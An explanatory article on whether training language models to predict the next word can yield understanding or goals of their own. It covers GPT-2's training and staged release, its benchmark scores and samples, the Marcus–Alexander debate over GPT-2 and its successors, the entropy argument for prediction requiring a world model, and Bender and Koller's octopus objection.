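# Can next-word prediction produce goal-directed intelligence? The argument since GPT-2

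## What is next-word prediction, and what was GPT-2?

Next-word prediction is a method of training a computer program on text. The program receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Billions of these adjustments produce a language model, which can estimate how almost any text will continue and can therefore also write. The method underlies ChatGPT, Claude and other widely used conversational systems, though their makers also train them in other ways afterwards.

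In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only on next-word prediction, yet it could answer some questions, summarise articles crudely and continue a story for a page. Researchers have argued ever since over what such training can produce. They disagree about competence, meaning whether it can produce a system that understands and solves problems, and about aims, meaning whether it can produce a system that pursues goals of its own. A system might have the competence without the aims, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

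### From text to probabilities

Strictly, a language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe building this vocabulary from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, by merging sequences that often occur together. Common words become single tokens, while rare names and misspellings are split into several. Since all digital text consists of bytes, the model can assign a probability to any string.

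At each point in a text the model's output is a list of 50,257 probabilities that add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where s₁ to sₙ are the tokens and the bar means "given". A program that only ever predicts one token ahead thus also assigns a probability to entire documents.

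*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", a network assigns "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

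Next-word prediction does not require a neural network. The simplest language model is a table of word pairs. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2019) describes one that a colleague wrote in the 1990s to generate mock paper titles in the style of the scientist Stuart Kauffman. In her sample sentence, "the" occurs five times, twice before "laws", so the table gives "laws" a probability of two in five after "the". Such a table ignores everything before the previous word, and extending it to longer sequences soon becomes impractical. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a table of pairs would need about 2.5 billion entries and a table of triples about 127 trillion, and most long sequences of tokens have never occurred anywhere. GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens into account, so it has to calculate its probabilities from something far more compact than a table of sequences.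 Much of the later dispute is over what that something is.

### The loss, and how training lowers it

Training needs a number for how badly a prediction went. This number, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log₂ p(true next token)

If a text begins "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" and the next token is "Greek", a model that gave "Greek" a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. The loss would be 2 bits for a probability of 1/4, 3 bits for 1/8, and zero for a probability of 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's whole vocabulary would have a loss of about 15.6 bits on every token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. Training reduces the average loss over many positions in many texts.

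The loss measures only how well the model predicted the next word in the text. If the writer from Athens had continued with "English", the model that put more probability on "Greek" would have had a high loss, even though its prediction was sensible. If a web page makes a false statement, a model that gave that statement a higher probability has a lower loss on that page.

Overconfidence also increases the average loss. Suppose that passages of this kind continue with "Greek" three-quarters of the time and "English" the rest. A model that assigns probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. A model that assigns 0.99 to "Greek" and 0.01 to "English" has a lower loss when the next word is "Greek", but its loss on "English" is so high that its average is 1.67 bits. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

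To lower the loss, training changes the network's parameters, also called weights: the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They start out random. The procedure, gradient descent, calculates for every weight w how the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η × (∂loss/∂w)

Here η sets the step size. Each step raises the true token's score and lowers the others. The change is large when the model gave the true token a low probability and close to zero when it was already almost certain of that token. Training consists entirely of repeating these steps over a large body of text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody labels the examples, and nobody tells the network what method to use.

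During training, the model always receives the real text. If it gave "Greek" a tiny probability, the training procedure records a large loss, adds "Greek" to the input anyway and moves on to the next token. The usual name for this is teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). It matters for the question of goals because the model's predictions during training don't affect what text it sees next.

### Generating text

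A model that predicts text can also write it. A sampling program picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. Given the prompt "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? A:", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" is added, it gives "Darwin" a high probability. The model is then basing its predictions partly on its own earlier output, which never happened in training.

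The same weights can produce text that looks more or less competent depending on the settings of the sampling program, which is separate from the trained network. Always taking the most probable token tends to produce dull, repetitive text, while sampling from the full list occasionally picks an odd token that makes a sentence strange. Temperature is a constant that divides all the scores before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. OpenAI produced the GPT-2 samples in its announcement with top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most probable tokens.

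### One forward pass

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes in the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token.

The pass begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. Every layer performs two operations. Attention brings information into each position from the positions before it, giving more weight to some than to others, so that the vector at "fluent" can take in something from "Athens". A feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Neither operation replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts in a formula:

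new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. *VISIT* (2023), a study of how information moves through GPT-2-type models, describes the same sequence. Because the sum builds up layer by layer, a researcher can inspect it partway through, or alter it and see how the output changes. Much of the later evidence on what models represent comes from such experiments.

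Attention lets each position in a text use what the network computed at earlier positions, but not at later ones. Only the last position therefore has access to the entire text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. But when the network makes a bad prediction late in a passage, training also adjusts the weights that produced the vectors earlier in it, so the network can learn to compute things early that only become useful later.

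### GPT-2 and its release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which described the model as "trained simply to predict the next word". GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages.

As a rough test of quality, OpenAI took those pages from links in Reddit posts that had earned at least three points of approval from other users of the discussion site. Radford and colleagues left out links from after December 2017, and they removed Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it. They did not train GPT-2 on any particular task, but the pages included questions followed by answers, articles followed by summaries, and English sentences that quote a French phrase and then translate it. Even the largest model could have learned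 more from this material, since its loss on unseen pages was still falling when training stopped.

OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions step by step and studying the effects of each.

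| Released in 2019 | Parameters in the paper | Parameters as OpenAI later gave them |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million |
| May | 345 million | 355 million |
| August | 762 million | 774 million |
| November | 1,542 million | 1,558 million |

Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that OpenAI took the final step on 5 November, when it released the full model. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and a survey by Cornell University researchers had found that readers were only slightly more likely to believe the full model's text than the previous version's.

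### Base models and post-trained models

OpenAI released GPT-2 as a base model, meaning that it was trained only on next-token prediction. A base model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

Post-training is any training that comes after this. In an early case, OpenAI trained the full GPT-2 model further on The New Yorker's non-fiction since 2007 and some older pieces, for Seabrook's article in the magazine, *The Next Word* (2019). The extra training took under an hour and brought the model's output closer to the magazine's style. The model was still trained to predict the next token, but on different text.

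Current assistants go through more stages of training than GPT-2 did. Jurafsky and Martin describe three that are usually used, starting with next-word prediction on a huge body of text. The second stage, instruction tuning, continues with the same loss on a collection of instructions and good responses. In the third, preference alignment, people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and developers then train the model, by reinforcement learning or a related method, to produce the kind of responses people preferred. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, so the model's outputs have consequences during training, unlike in the earlier stages.

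This makes today's systems harder to use as evidence. If a current assistant carries out a plan over several hours, its behaviour alone cannot show whether prediction, the later training stages or both produced it. Experiments on base models give more direct evidence of what prediction can do by itself.

### Passing a test by whatever means

Gradient descent keeps changes to a model that lower its loss, whatever method the model uses to predict. A memorised phrase, a rule of thumb and a detailed representation of the situation all give the same loss if they put the same probability on the right token. For example, Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often answered "who" questions about a document with a name from the document. This rule is crude, but it is right often enough to help with prediction.

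The same words can also describe the trained model, meaning that the network itself has some standard of success, looks for ways to meet it, and tries another way when the first one fails. Mitchell considered this possibility in 2019, after a smaller version of GPT-2 continued her prompt about vaccines with a fluent but false argument. The passage seemed intentional, which unnerved her, and she asked how much of the intention was real and how much she was projecting.

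Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform the tasks it finds in text "in order to better predict them". That may mean only that training favours weights that perform the tasks, because doing so lowers the loss. It may also suggest that the model performs the tasks with the goal of predicting better. It is easy to confuse the two readings. The paper's results concern performance, so they support the first reading but are not evidence for or against the second.

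GPT-2's results on a test called LAMBADA seem to be evidence that it wasn't looking for ways to pass. The test asks for the last word of a passage, and most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. The researchers had to add a filter to make use of the fact that the sentence ended there. This is weak evidence, though, because the input didn't indicate that GPT-2 was taking a test or that only one word remained.

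The training objective does not settle the question either. In this kind of training, the real text is fed in at every step whatever the model predicted, so a model could not lower its loss by trying to influence what comes next. But the loss measures only the output probabilities. A network that found them by searching among options would get the same loss as one that computed the same probabilities with fixed rules, and gradient descent could produce either.

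## What did GPT-2 do that started the argument?

GPT-2 could do tasks nobody had trained it for. Until then, a program that translated sentences or answered questions about a document had usually learned from thousands of solved examples of that one task. Radford and colleagues left GPT-2's weights unchanged and described each task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. Researchers call this zero-shot testing, though the term isn't quite accurate here because the prompts for translation and factual questions contained some solved examples.

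### The scores

| Test | Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test | Pick the missing noun from ten words | 93.3% | Earlier best 85.7%, people 96% |
| Winograd schemas | Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | Earlier best 63.7%, people above 92% |
| LAMBADA | Give the last word of a passage | 63.2% | Earlier best 59.2%, people above 95% |
| CoQA | Answer questions about a document | 55 | People 89 |
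| News articles | Summarise | 21.4 | Three random sentences 21.0, best system 32.8 |
| French to English | Translate | 11.5 | Best system trained without paired translations 33.5 |
| English to French | Translate | 5 | Word-for-word substitution slightly higher |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions | 4.1% | Systems that search documents 30–50% |

GPT-2 did best on the tests closest to its training. In the Children's Book Test, a model must pick which of ten words fills a gap in a sentence. The researchers had GPT-2 calculate how probable the sentence was with each word and counted the most probable version as its answer. LAMBADA also involves predicting one word, but its designers chose passages where people need at least 50 tokens of context to predict it. Researchers often report results on such tests as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits.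 It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on LAMBADA from 99.8 to 8.6, and OpenAI estimated that people would score about 1 to 2.

Reading comprehension was the biggest surprise. On a test called CoQA, GPT-2 was given a document, the conversation about it so far and the marker "A:". Answers were scored by how much their wording overlapped with people's answers. GPT-2 scored 55, matching or beating three of four baseline systems, all of which had learned from more than 127,000 questions and answers. Part of its score came from crude rules like the one it used for "who" questions. One document described the 2008 Olympic torch relay, which went up Mount Everest. When asked whether the relay had climbed any mountains, most people answered yes. GPT-2 answered "Everest", which is the relevant fact from the passage but doesn't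 fit a yes-or-no question.

To get GPT-2 to summarize a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after it. The letters stand for "too long; didn't read", and people on the web often put them before a summary. By the standard measure of word overlap, GPT-2's summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and much worse than its first three sentences. They also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. But the score dropped by 6.4 points without "TL;DR:", so although GPT-2 summarized badly, it had evidently learned that a summary often follows those letters.

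The translation scores are low, but Radford and colleagues had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training text. They found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes, roughly a five-hundredth of what translation researchers normally used. GPT-2 was better at translating into English because it could use what it had learned about English sentences, but well-formed English could hide serious mistakes. One French sentence was about a man whose free hernia operation would let him work again. In GPT-2's translation, the operation "would not allow him to travel". It had apparently mistranslated *travailler* ("to work") as "travel" and added a "not".

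GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly, which made it close to useless as a product for that purpose. The questions are hard to answer without looking anything up, and Radford got only 14 right when he tried 100 of them himself. The smallest of the four models did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question, which gets 1% right. But the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to its answers were a useful indication of which ones were likely to be right. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it was right 63.1% of the time. Of its 30 most confident answers, 22 were correct, including Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The eight wrong answers included California as the largest US state and Montana as the state on Montana's western border.

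A model could also do well on such tests by having seen them before. Radford and colleagues therefore searched the training text for eight-word sequences from the test sets. They found some, but excluding every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%. CoQA came out after the training pages were collected, so GPT-2 cannot have seen its questions. GPT-2 did recite the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in the training text. In most of its samples, though, less than 1% of the eight-word sequences came from the training text, compared with a median of 2.6% for web pages written by people. So GPT-2 was not pasting together long stretches of other people's text, though it may still have been combining much smaller pieces.

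### The samples and their first readers

Outside the field, people argued mostly about the stories and essays that OpenAI published with the announcement, rather than about CoQA. OpenAI had picked these samples by hand, and the most famous one, about unicorns, was the best of ten attempts. OpenAI estimated that about half of the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. GPT-2 could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

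The prompt for the unicorn sample was two sentences about a scientist who finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a science news story. It invented an evolutionary biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, quoted him in the right places and kept him in the story to the end. It also returned to the unicorns' English several paragraphs later. But its first sentence named the unicorns for "their distinctive horn", and its second gave them four horns. Later it wrote that they might descend from a human and a unicorn, which doesn't explain where that unicorn came from.

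Another sample is an answer to a homework question about the causes of the American Civil War. It compares slavery and states' rights as causes, addresses the reader, and breaks off to start again, much as a student might. It also attributes John Adams's line about the Constitution to Thomas Jefferson, and describes one popular view of the war as both entirely about the South and unrelated to it.

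In the third example, GPT-2 continued a sentence in which Legolas and Gimli, two of Tolkien's heroes, attack a band of orcs. It added Aragorn and Gandalf, whom the prompt hadn't named, and had the heroes win and make speeches about their victory. But the story is inconsistent. Gimli was in the thick of the battle but "hadn't taken part in it", the battle is both the first great one and the last in Middle-earth, and there are suddenly two Rings.

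The psychiatrist Scott Alexander discussed the last two samples on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019). He thought that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world", and that GPT-2 had picked up a rudimentary understanding of the Civil War while learning to predict text about it. The battle reminded him of a dream. In one theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report, and the senses correct it while we're awake. In a dream, the predictions continue without correction. GPT-2 likewise continues from a prompt with nothing to check its predictions against.

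This fits how GPT-2 works in one respect. When it generates text, unlike in training, it has to build on its own mistakes, so a long sample can drift. But drift doesn't explain the four horns, which appear in the second sentence. Alexander admitted that he didn't follow all of the neuroscience, and he also offered a simpler idea, that any weak predictor may produce dreamlike text because keeping characters and settings consistent is the hardest part of predicting text. That explains the horns better. It also implies that stronger predictors should make fewer such mistakes, which people could later check.

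A machine learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was still only a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander replied in a second post that people also blend what they have read, and that GPT-2 and a human writer differ only in how finely they do it. He used plagiarism as an example. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a more careful one changes some words, and a still more careful one rebuilds the whole sentence. The most careful keeps only the idea and expresses it in new words, which we no longer call plagiarism.

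That holds only if grasping an idea differs from swapping words only in degree. If it requires a different kind of ability, such as keeping track of what a text is about, then finer blending may never produce it. The overlap figures show that GPT-2 went well beyond careless plagiarism, but they can't show which view is right.

Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) drew conclusions about GPT-2's readers. She reported that all of OpenAI's samples looked normal to her when she skimmed them, and that she noticed the absurdities only when she concentrated. In the battle sample, for example, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In a sample about a resurrected John F. Kennedy, scientists take tissue from his chest to rebuild his brain. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws.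 She also noticed that her attention depended on the subject. She saw at once that a passage on Spanish history was nonsense, but one about video games, which don't interest her, seemed fine.

She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a person by its words, "against humans on autopilot". Her observations are informal, and she knew beforehand that a machine had written the samples. Even so, they are a good reason to distrust a general impression that a text shows understanding, because style alone can create that impression. To find out more, someone had to give GPT-2 tasks where style would not help.

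### Marcus's tests

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had long argued that minds need some built-in structure to learn, such as ways of representing objects, time and causes. GPT-2 had almost none, so in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020) he treated it as a test of the opposite view, that experience can supply nearly everything. He traced that view to the philosopher John Locke.

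Marcus acknowledged that GPT-2's sentences were nearly always grammatical, that it kept to the topic and the people in a passage, that it handled typing errors, and that it sometimes answered simple factual questions correctly. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". It gave Italian for Rome, Portuguese for Rio de Janeiro and Mandarin for Shanghai, although no one had given it a list of places and languages.

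Then he tried smaller places, which the training text presumably mentions less often. GPT-2 wrote that someone from Mykonos, a Greek island, spoke fluent Creole. It gave English for Hamburg and Spanish for Cleveland and Trenton. Only Figueres, in Spain, fitted the earlier pattern. He also stated in a prompt that Delphi is in Greece, then asked what language a man from Delphi most likely speaks. Three attempts produced Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". GPT-2 correctly followed these prompts with a language, but it was often the wrong one.

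Other prompts required it to keep track of a situation:

- Two trophies are on a table and someone adds another. GPT-2 gave the total as five.
- There are four plates with one cookie on each. GPT-2 counted 24 cookies.
- Everyone in Springfield loves Susan, and Peter lives in Springfield. From this it should follow that Peter loves Susan. In one attempt GPT-2 concluded that he "didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight", and in another that he had no love for her.
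- A is bigger than B, and B is bigger than C. GPT-2 concluded that A is bigger than B, which repeats the first premise.

GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark of his own, which he had presented at a conference the month before. He didn't give a score for people or for guessing, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Marcus's explanation was that GPT-2 predicts text without interpreting it. A model can learn that a number follows "the total number is" just from seeing many similar sentences, but to get the number right, it has to work out what happened on the table. He thought GPT-2 couldn't track objects and events this way, and he rejected OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would amount to understanding. In response to the coherent conversations people had seen, he pointed out that *The Economist* had discarded four worse answers for every one it printed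 in its "interview" with GPT-2.

These tests show that GPT-2 was unreliable, as its 4.1% score on factual questions also suggests. They are weaker evidence that it had no idea of what was going on. Marcus judged its continuations as answers, but nothing in the prompts indicated that a correct answer was wanted, and a story can easily continue with a ghost. He also remarked that the answers varied wildly from one attempt to the next, so we can't infer much from a single wrong answer about the probability the model gave to the right one. Looking at those probabilities directly would have been more informative, for example by comparing "three" with "five" after the prompt about trophies.

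In 2019, a blogger on the forum LessWrong had already answered some of Marcus's earlier criticism, while accepting many of GPT-2's failures. The blogger recalled that in the early 2000s researchers were still arguing about whether a neural network could form the English past tense properly. GPT-2 now handled grammar, idiom, tone and style all at once. The blogger argued that either GPT-2 had the mental machinery linguists had thought necessary for this, or writing well doesn't need that machinery. Either would be a discovery about language, so the blogger could not see why scholars of language treated GPT-2 only as a failed attempt at AI. The argument doesn't settle whether GPT-2 understood anything, but it makes fluency harder to dismiss as trivial, since nobody had been able to build it before.

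### The same prompts on later models

OpenAI released a much larger successor, GPT-3, in 2020. Two years later Alexander gave an advanced version of it nine of Marcus's prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and reported the results in *My Bet*, a post on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten. For each prompt he also tried a similar one of his own, in case OpenAI had fixed the published examples by hand. By his count, GPT-3 got between five and seven of the nine right. It now gave totals of three trophies and four cookies, and gave Greek and German as the languages of people from Mykonos and Hamburg. It still failed a prompt about a broken water bottle, giving a third of a litre as the amount left after all the water had come out. Alexander did not repeat the Springfield syllogism.

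He thought that some of the remaining mistakes came from how the questions were worded. GPT-3 still continued "I grew up in Trenton" by making the speaker fluent in Spanish, and then had her describe herself as a proud Latina. Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a sensible prediction of what someone would write. When he instead asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

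By then Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis had published a second set of failures, from the original GPT-3. In one, a man drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it and dies. In another, someone whose table is too wide for a doorway saws the door in half. Alexander tried six of these prompts on the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In its answer to the table problem, the person now took the legs off the table. Alexander argued that each failure Marcus had picked as a sign of something missing disappeared within a year or two in a bigger model of much the same kind, though he didn't claim that Marcus was wrong about intelligence in general.

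Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". Larger models had more data about how people use words, he argued, but still had no model of the world, so anyone could find new ways to break them. Davis broke GPT-3 on his first try with a prompt that had become popular for improving its reasoning. He told it that a cow had died the day before and asked when the cow would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, because that is how long a new cow takes to be born.

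Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method, which retested only the questions the older model got wrong and so could not reveal any that the newer one had started to get wrong. When Davis went through the full set from the second article, he found fewer wild answers and some new correct ones, but also some answers that had become worse, and a more modest improvement overall. Retesting only failures can also exaggerate progress when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, because it will get some of the questions right the second time even if the model hasn't changed. Marcus and Davis had chosen their examples for being failures, so some apparent progress was to be expected.

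Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) because he expected them to succeed. Marcus and Alexander agreed that the next model would fix many of the old mistakes and that critics would find new ones, but they disagreed about whether this could continue until no important failures were left.

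GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A LessWrong post that month, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's article correctly. Commenters suggested that it might have learned the prompts in training, since they had been on the web for years. One commenter reworded a couple of them, and GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the web pages mostly contained the wrong answers, so memorising them wouldn't obviously help. GPT-4 still failed at some other tasks, such as counting the words in a sentence. One commenter proposed that a fairer test of Marcus's view would be to build a benchmark that each new model continues to fail, which should be possible if some kinds of problem really are beyond these models.

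The retests are good evidence that particular mistakes don't prove a permanent limit, but they are less useful for deciding what prediction alone can do. Marcus said the version of GPT-3 then in use was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, and GPT-4 had also had post-training. That extra training may explain some of the improvement, since a model trained to follow instructions is more likely to treat "the total number is" as a request for a sum than as the start of an anecdote.

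GPT-2 may already have had many of these abilities in an unreliable form. *larger language models may disappoint you*, another LessWrong post, suggested that bigger models mostly "de-noise" what small ones can do. This would explain why GPT-2 got Athens right and Mykonos wrong, and why it gave the right answer for Delphi in one attempt out of three. It would also mean that Marcus's "no idea" was too strong for GPT-2, though his complaint about reliability was fair.

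### Chess, and the question of aims

The Gradient mentioned in passing that some people had applied GPT-2 to chess. This requires no change to the model's design, because a game can be written as a list of moves. After further training on such lists, GPT-2 can continue one as it would any other text. The list doesn't include the board position after each move. To keep making legal moves late in an unfamiliar game, a model would have to work out the position from the moves, or calculate something that serves the same purpose. Chess is a stricter test of tracking than cookies on plates, because a continuation that reads like chess but ignores the position will usually be illegal.

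Playing good moves doesn't show that a model is trying to win. Training on game records rewards it for predicting every move in them, including blunders and the loser's moves. A model could play well because the games in its training data contained mostly good moves.

The published samples raise the same difficulty. Aragorn fights to defeat the orcs and Dr. Pérez wants to explain the unicorns, but these are characters' aims, and a model can write about aims without having any. GPT-2's mistakes don't show that it had no aims either, since a system can have a goal and be too incompetent to pursue it consistently. Marcus and Alexander tested whether the model got things right. To learn whether it had aims, they would have had to test whether it steered towards some outcome, for instance by blocking one way of reaching it and checking whether the model found another.

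## Does predicting text well require understanding the world?

Many researchers think GPT-2's miscounting of cookies and trophies is linked to how far it was from predicting text as well as possible. They argue that a perfect predictor would have to keep track of what a text describes, so training that keeps lowering the loss must eventually teach a model to do this. On this view, understanding a text means having an internal representation of the situation it describes, called a world model, and using it to predict.

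### The entropy argument

Take all the ways in which texts with a certain beginning continue. Let p(x) be how often the next token is x, and q(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The average loss then splits into two parts:

average loss = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. No model can reduce it. The second part is the divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can reduce this part, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. For the writers from Athens, the entropy is 0.81 bits, so the other 0.86 of the overconfident model's 1.67 bits were divergence.

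To bring the divergence to zero, a model must assign the right probabilities after every passage, and those depend on whatever produced the text. For example, the number at the end of a sum depends on arithmetic, and the next move in a chess record depends on the position and the players' skill. Learning which words tend to follow which reduces the divergence at first, but what then remains comes from passages that require more than those statistics to predict.

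In 2019 Sutskever told The New Yorker that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". Marcus later quoted the remark in The Gradient.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) makes the argument by following a model's loss, measured in bits per character, as it falls. A model that guesses at random among the 256 possible bytes has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers that to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, though the model may still write that Washington was president after Jefferson. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text and estimated the entropy of English at 0.6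 to 1.3 bits. Gwern argues that closing the gap between a good model and a person requires most of what we call intelligence, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, or remembering that a character died ten sentences ago.

Marcus replied to Sutskever that prediction is only one component of comprehension. People understand many sentences they would never have predicted. Shakespeare's audience probably didn't expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they could understand the comparison. Marcus thinks comprehension means interpreting what someone has said.

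This shows that prediction and understanding are different, but Sutskever's claim can still be true. He needs only that perfect prediction would require understanding, and a person who understands a text without predicting it is no counterexample. A perfect predictor wouldn't foresee every word of Shakespeare either, because its average loss would still equal the entropy of the text. Marcus's example of the trophies also fits the entropy argument, because a model that infers that there are three of them will give "three" a higher probability than a model that merely expects some number. Sutskever and Marcus really disagree about whether training can produce a perfect predictor.

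### How little the hard tokens count

Suppose that one token in every 1,000 depends on reasoning, and that a model learns to reason well enough to raise its probability for the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss on that token falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15, which saves 3.17 bits. Averaged over all the tokens, the saving is tiny:

3.17 bits / 1,000 tokens ≈ 0.003 bits per token

A model could lower its loss just as much without any reasoning by raising the probability of every correct token by about 0.2%, for example from 0.5 to 0.501. Learning more names and stock phrases might be enough. The average loss can therefore keep falling whether or not the model has learned to reason. Gwern gives a similar example, a sentence saying that Janelle likes ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Guessing the pronoun at random, instead of always getting it right, raises a model's loss on that sentence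 by less than 0.02 bits per character.

A shortcut, a rule that usually gives the right answer without the reasoning, can also provide most of the benefit. If it raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.8, it saves 3 of the 3.17 bits. Real reasoning would then save only another 0.17 bits, on one token in a thousand.

But these tokens can still affect training even if their contribution to the average is small. A billion tokens of text would contain a million of them, and a badly wrong prediction changes the weights more than a nearly right one. Whether this is enough for the model to learn the reasoning depends on how hard the reasoning is to learn and how much of the easier material the model has yet to absorb, and we can't determine either from the entropy argument.

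### What a model can reach in practice

Gwern had raised this doubt himself. He called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, because there are also algorithms that would solve any problem, but only on a computer larger than the universe. He thought learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or a model might use up its capacity learning more facts and phrases. GPT-3 changed his mind. It was similar in design to GPT-2 but over a hundred times larger, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

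The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you*, mostly written in July 2021, questioned that last step. It accepted that the loss would keep falling, and that a model which had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of human abilities. But it argued that this doesn't establish how soon the abilities would arrive. If most of them come only with the last tiny fraction of a bit of improvement in the loss, a model might need vastly more computing power than anyone could supply before it became noticeably smarter.

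So the argument depended on whether GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, and the author thought the evidence was poor. On most tasks, GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. The examples may also have done little more than show GPT-3 which task to do. When another researcher, janus, tested it on translation from French without examples, it often failed because it didn't attempt a translation. That would mean the bigger model was better at recognizing which task to do, but not necessarily better at French.

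The post's forecasts have held up less well than the objection. It predicted that larger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that "little will come of it". It also claimed that abilities improve gradually with size, which the author had to qualify by November 2021. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, included two tasks on which models suddenly improved at around 100 billion parameters. Language models now solve mathematics and programming problems that were far beyond GPT-3, though not through prediction training alone. The entropy argument still gives no way to calculate the loss at which a particular ability will appear.

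### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more basic objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), arguing that even unlimited text would not be enough to learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to fight the bear off with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

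Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between language and something outside it, such as what a speaker is trying to get across. Because text contains only the language side of that link, they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

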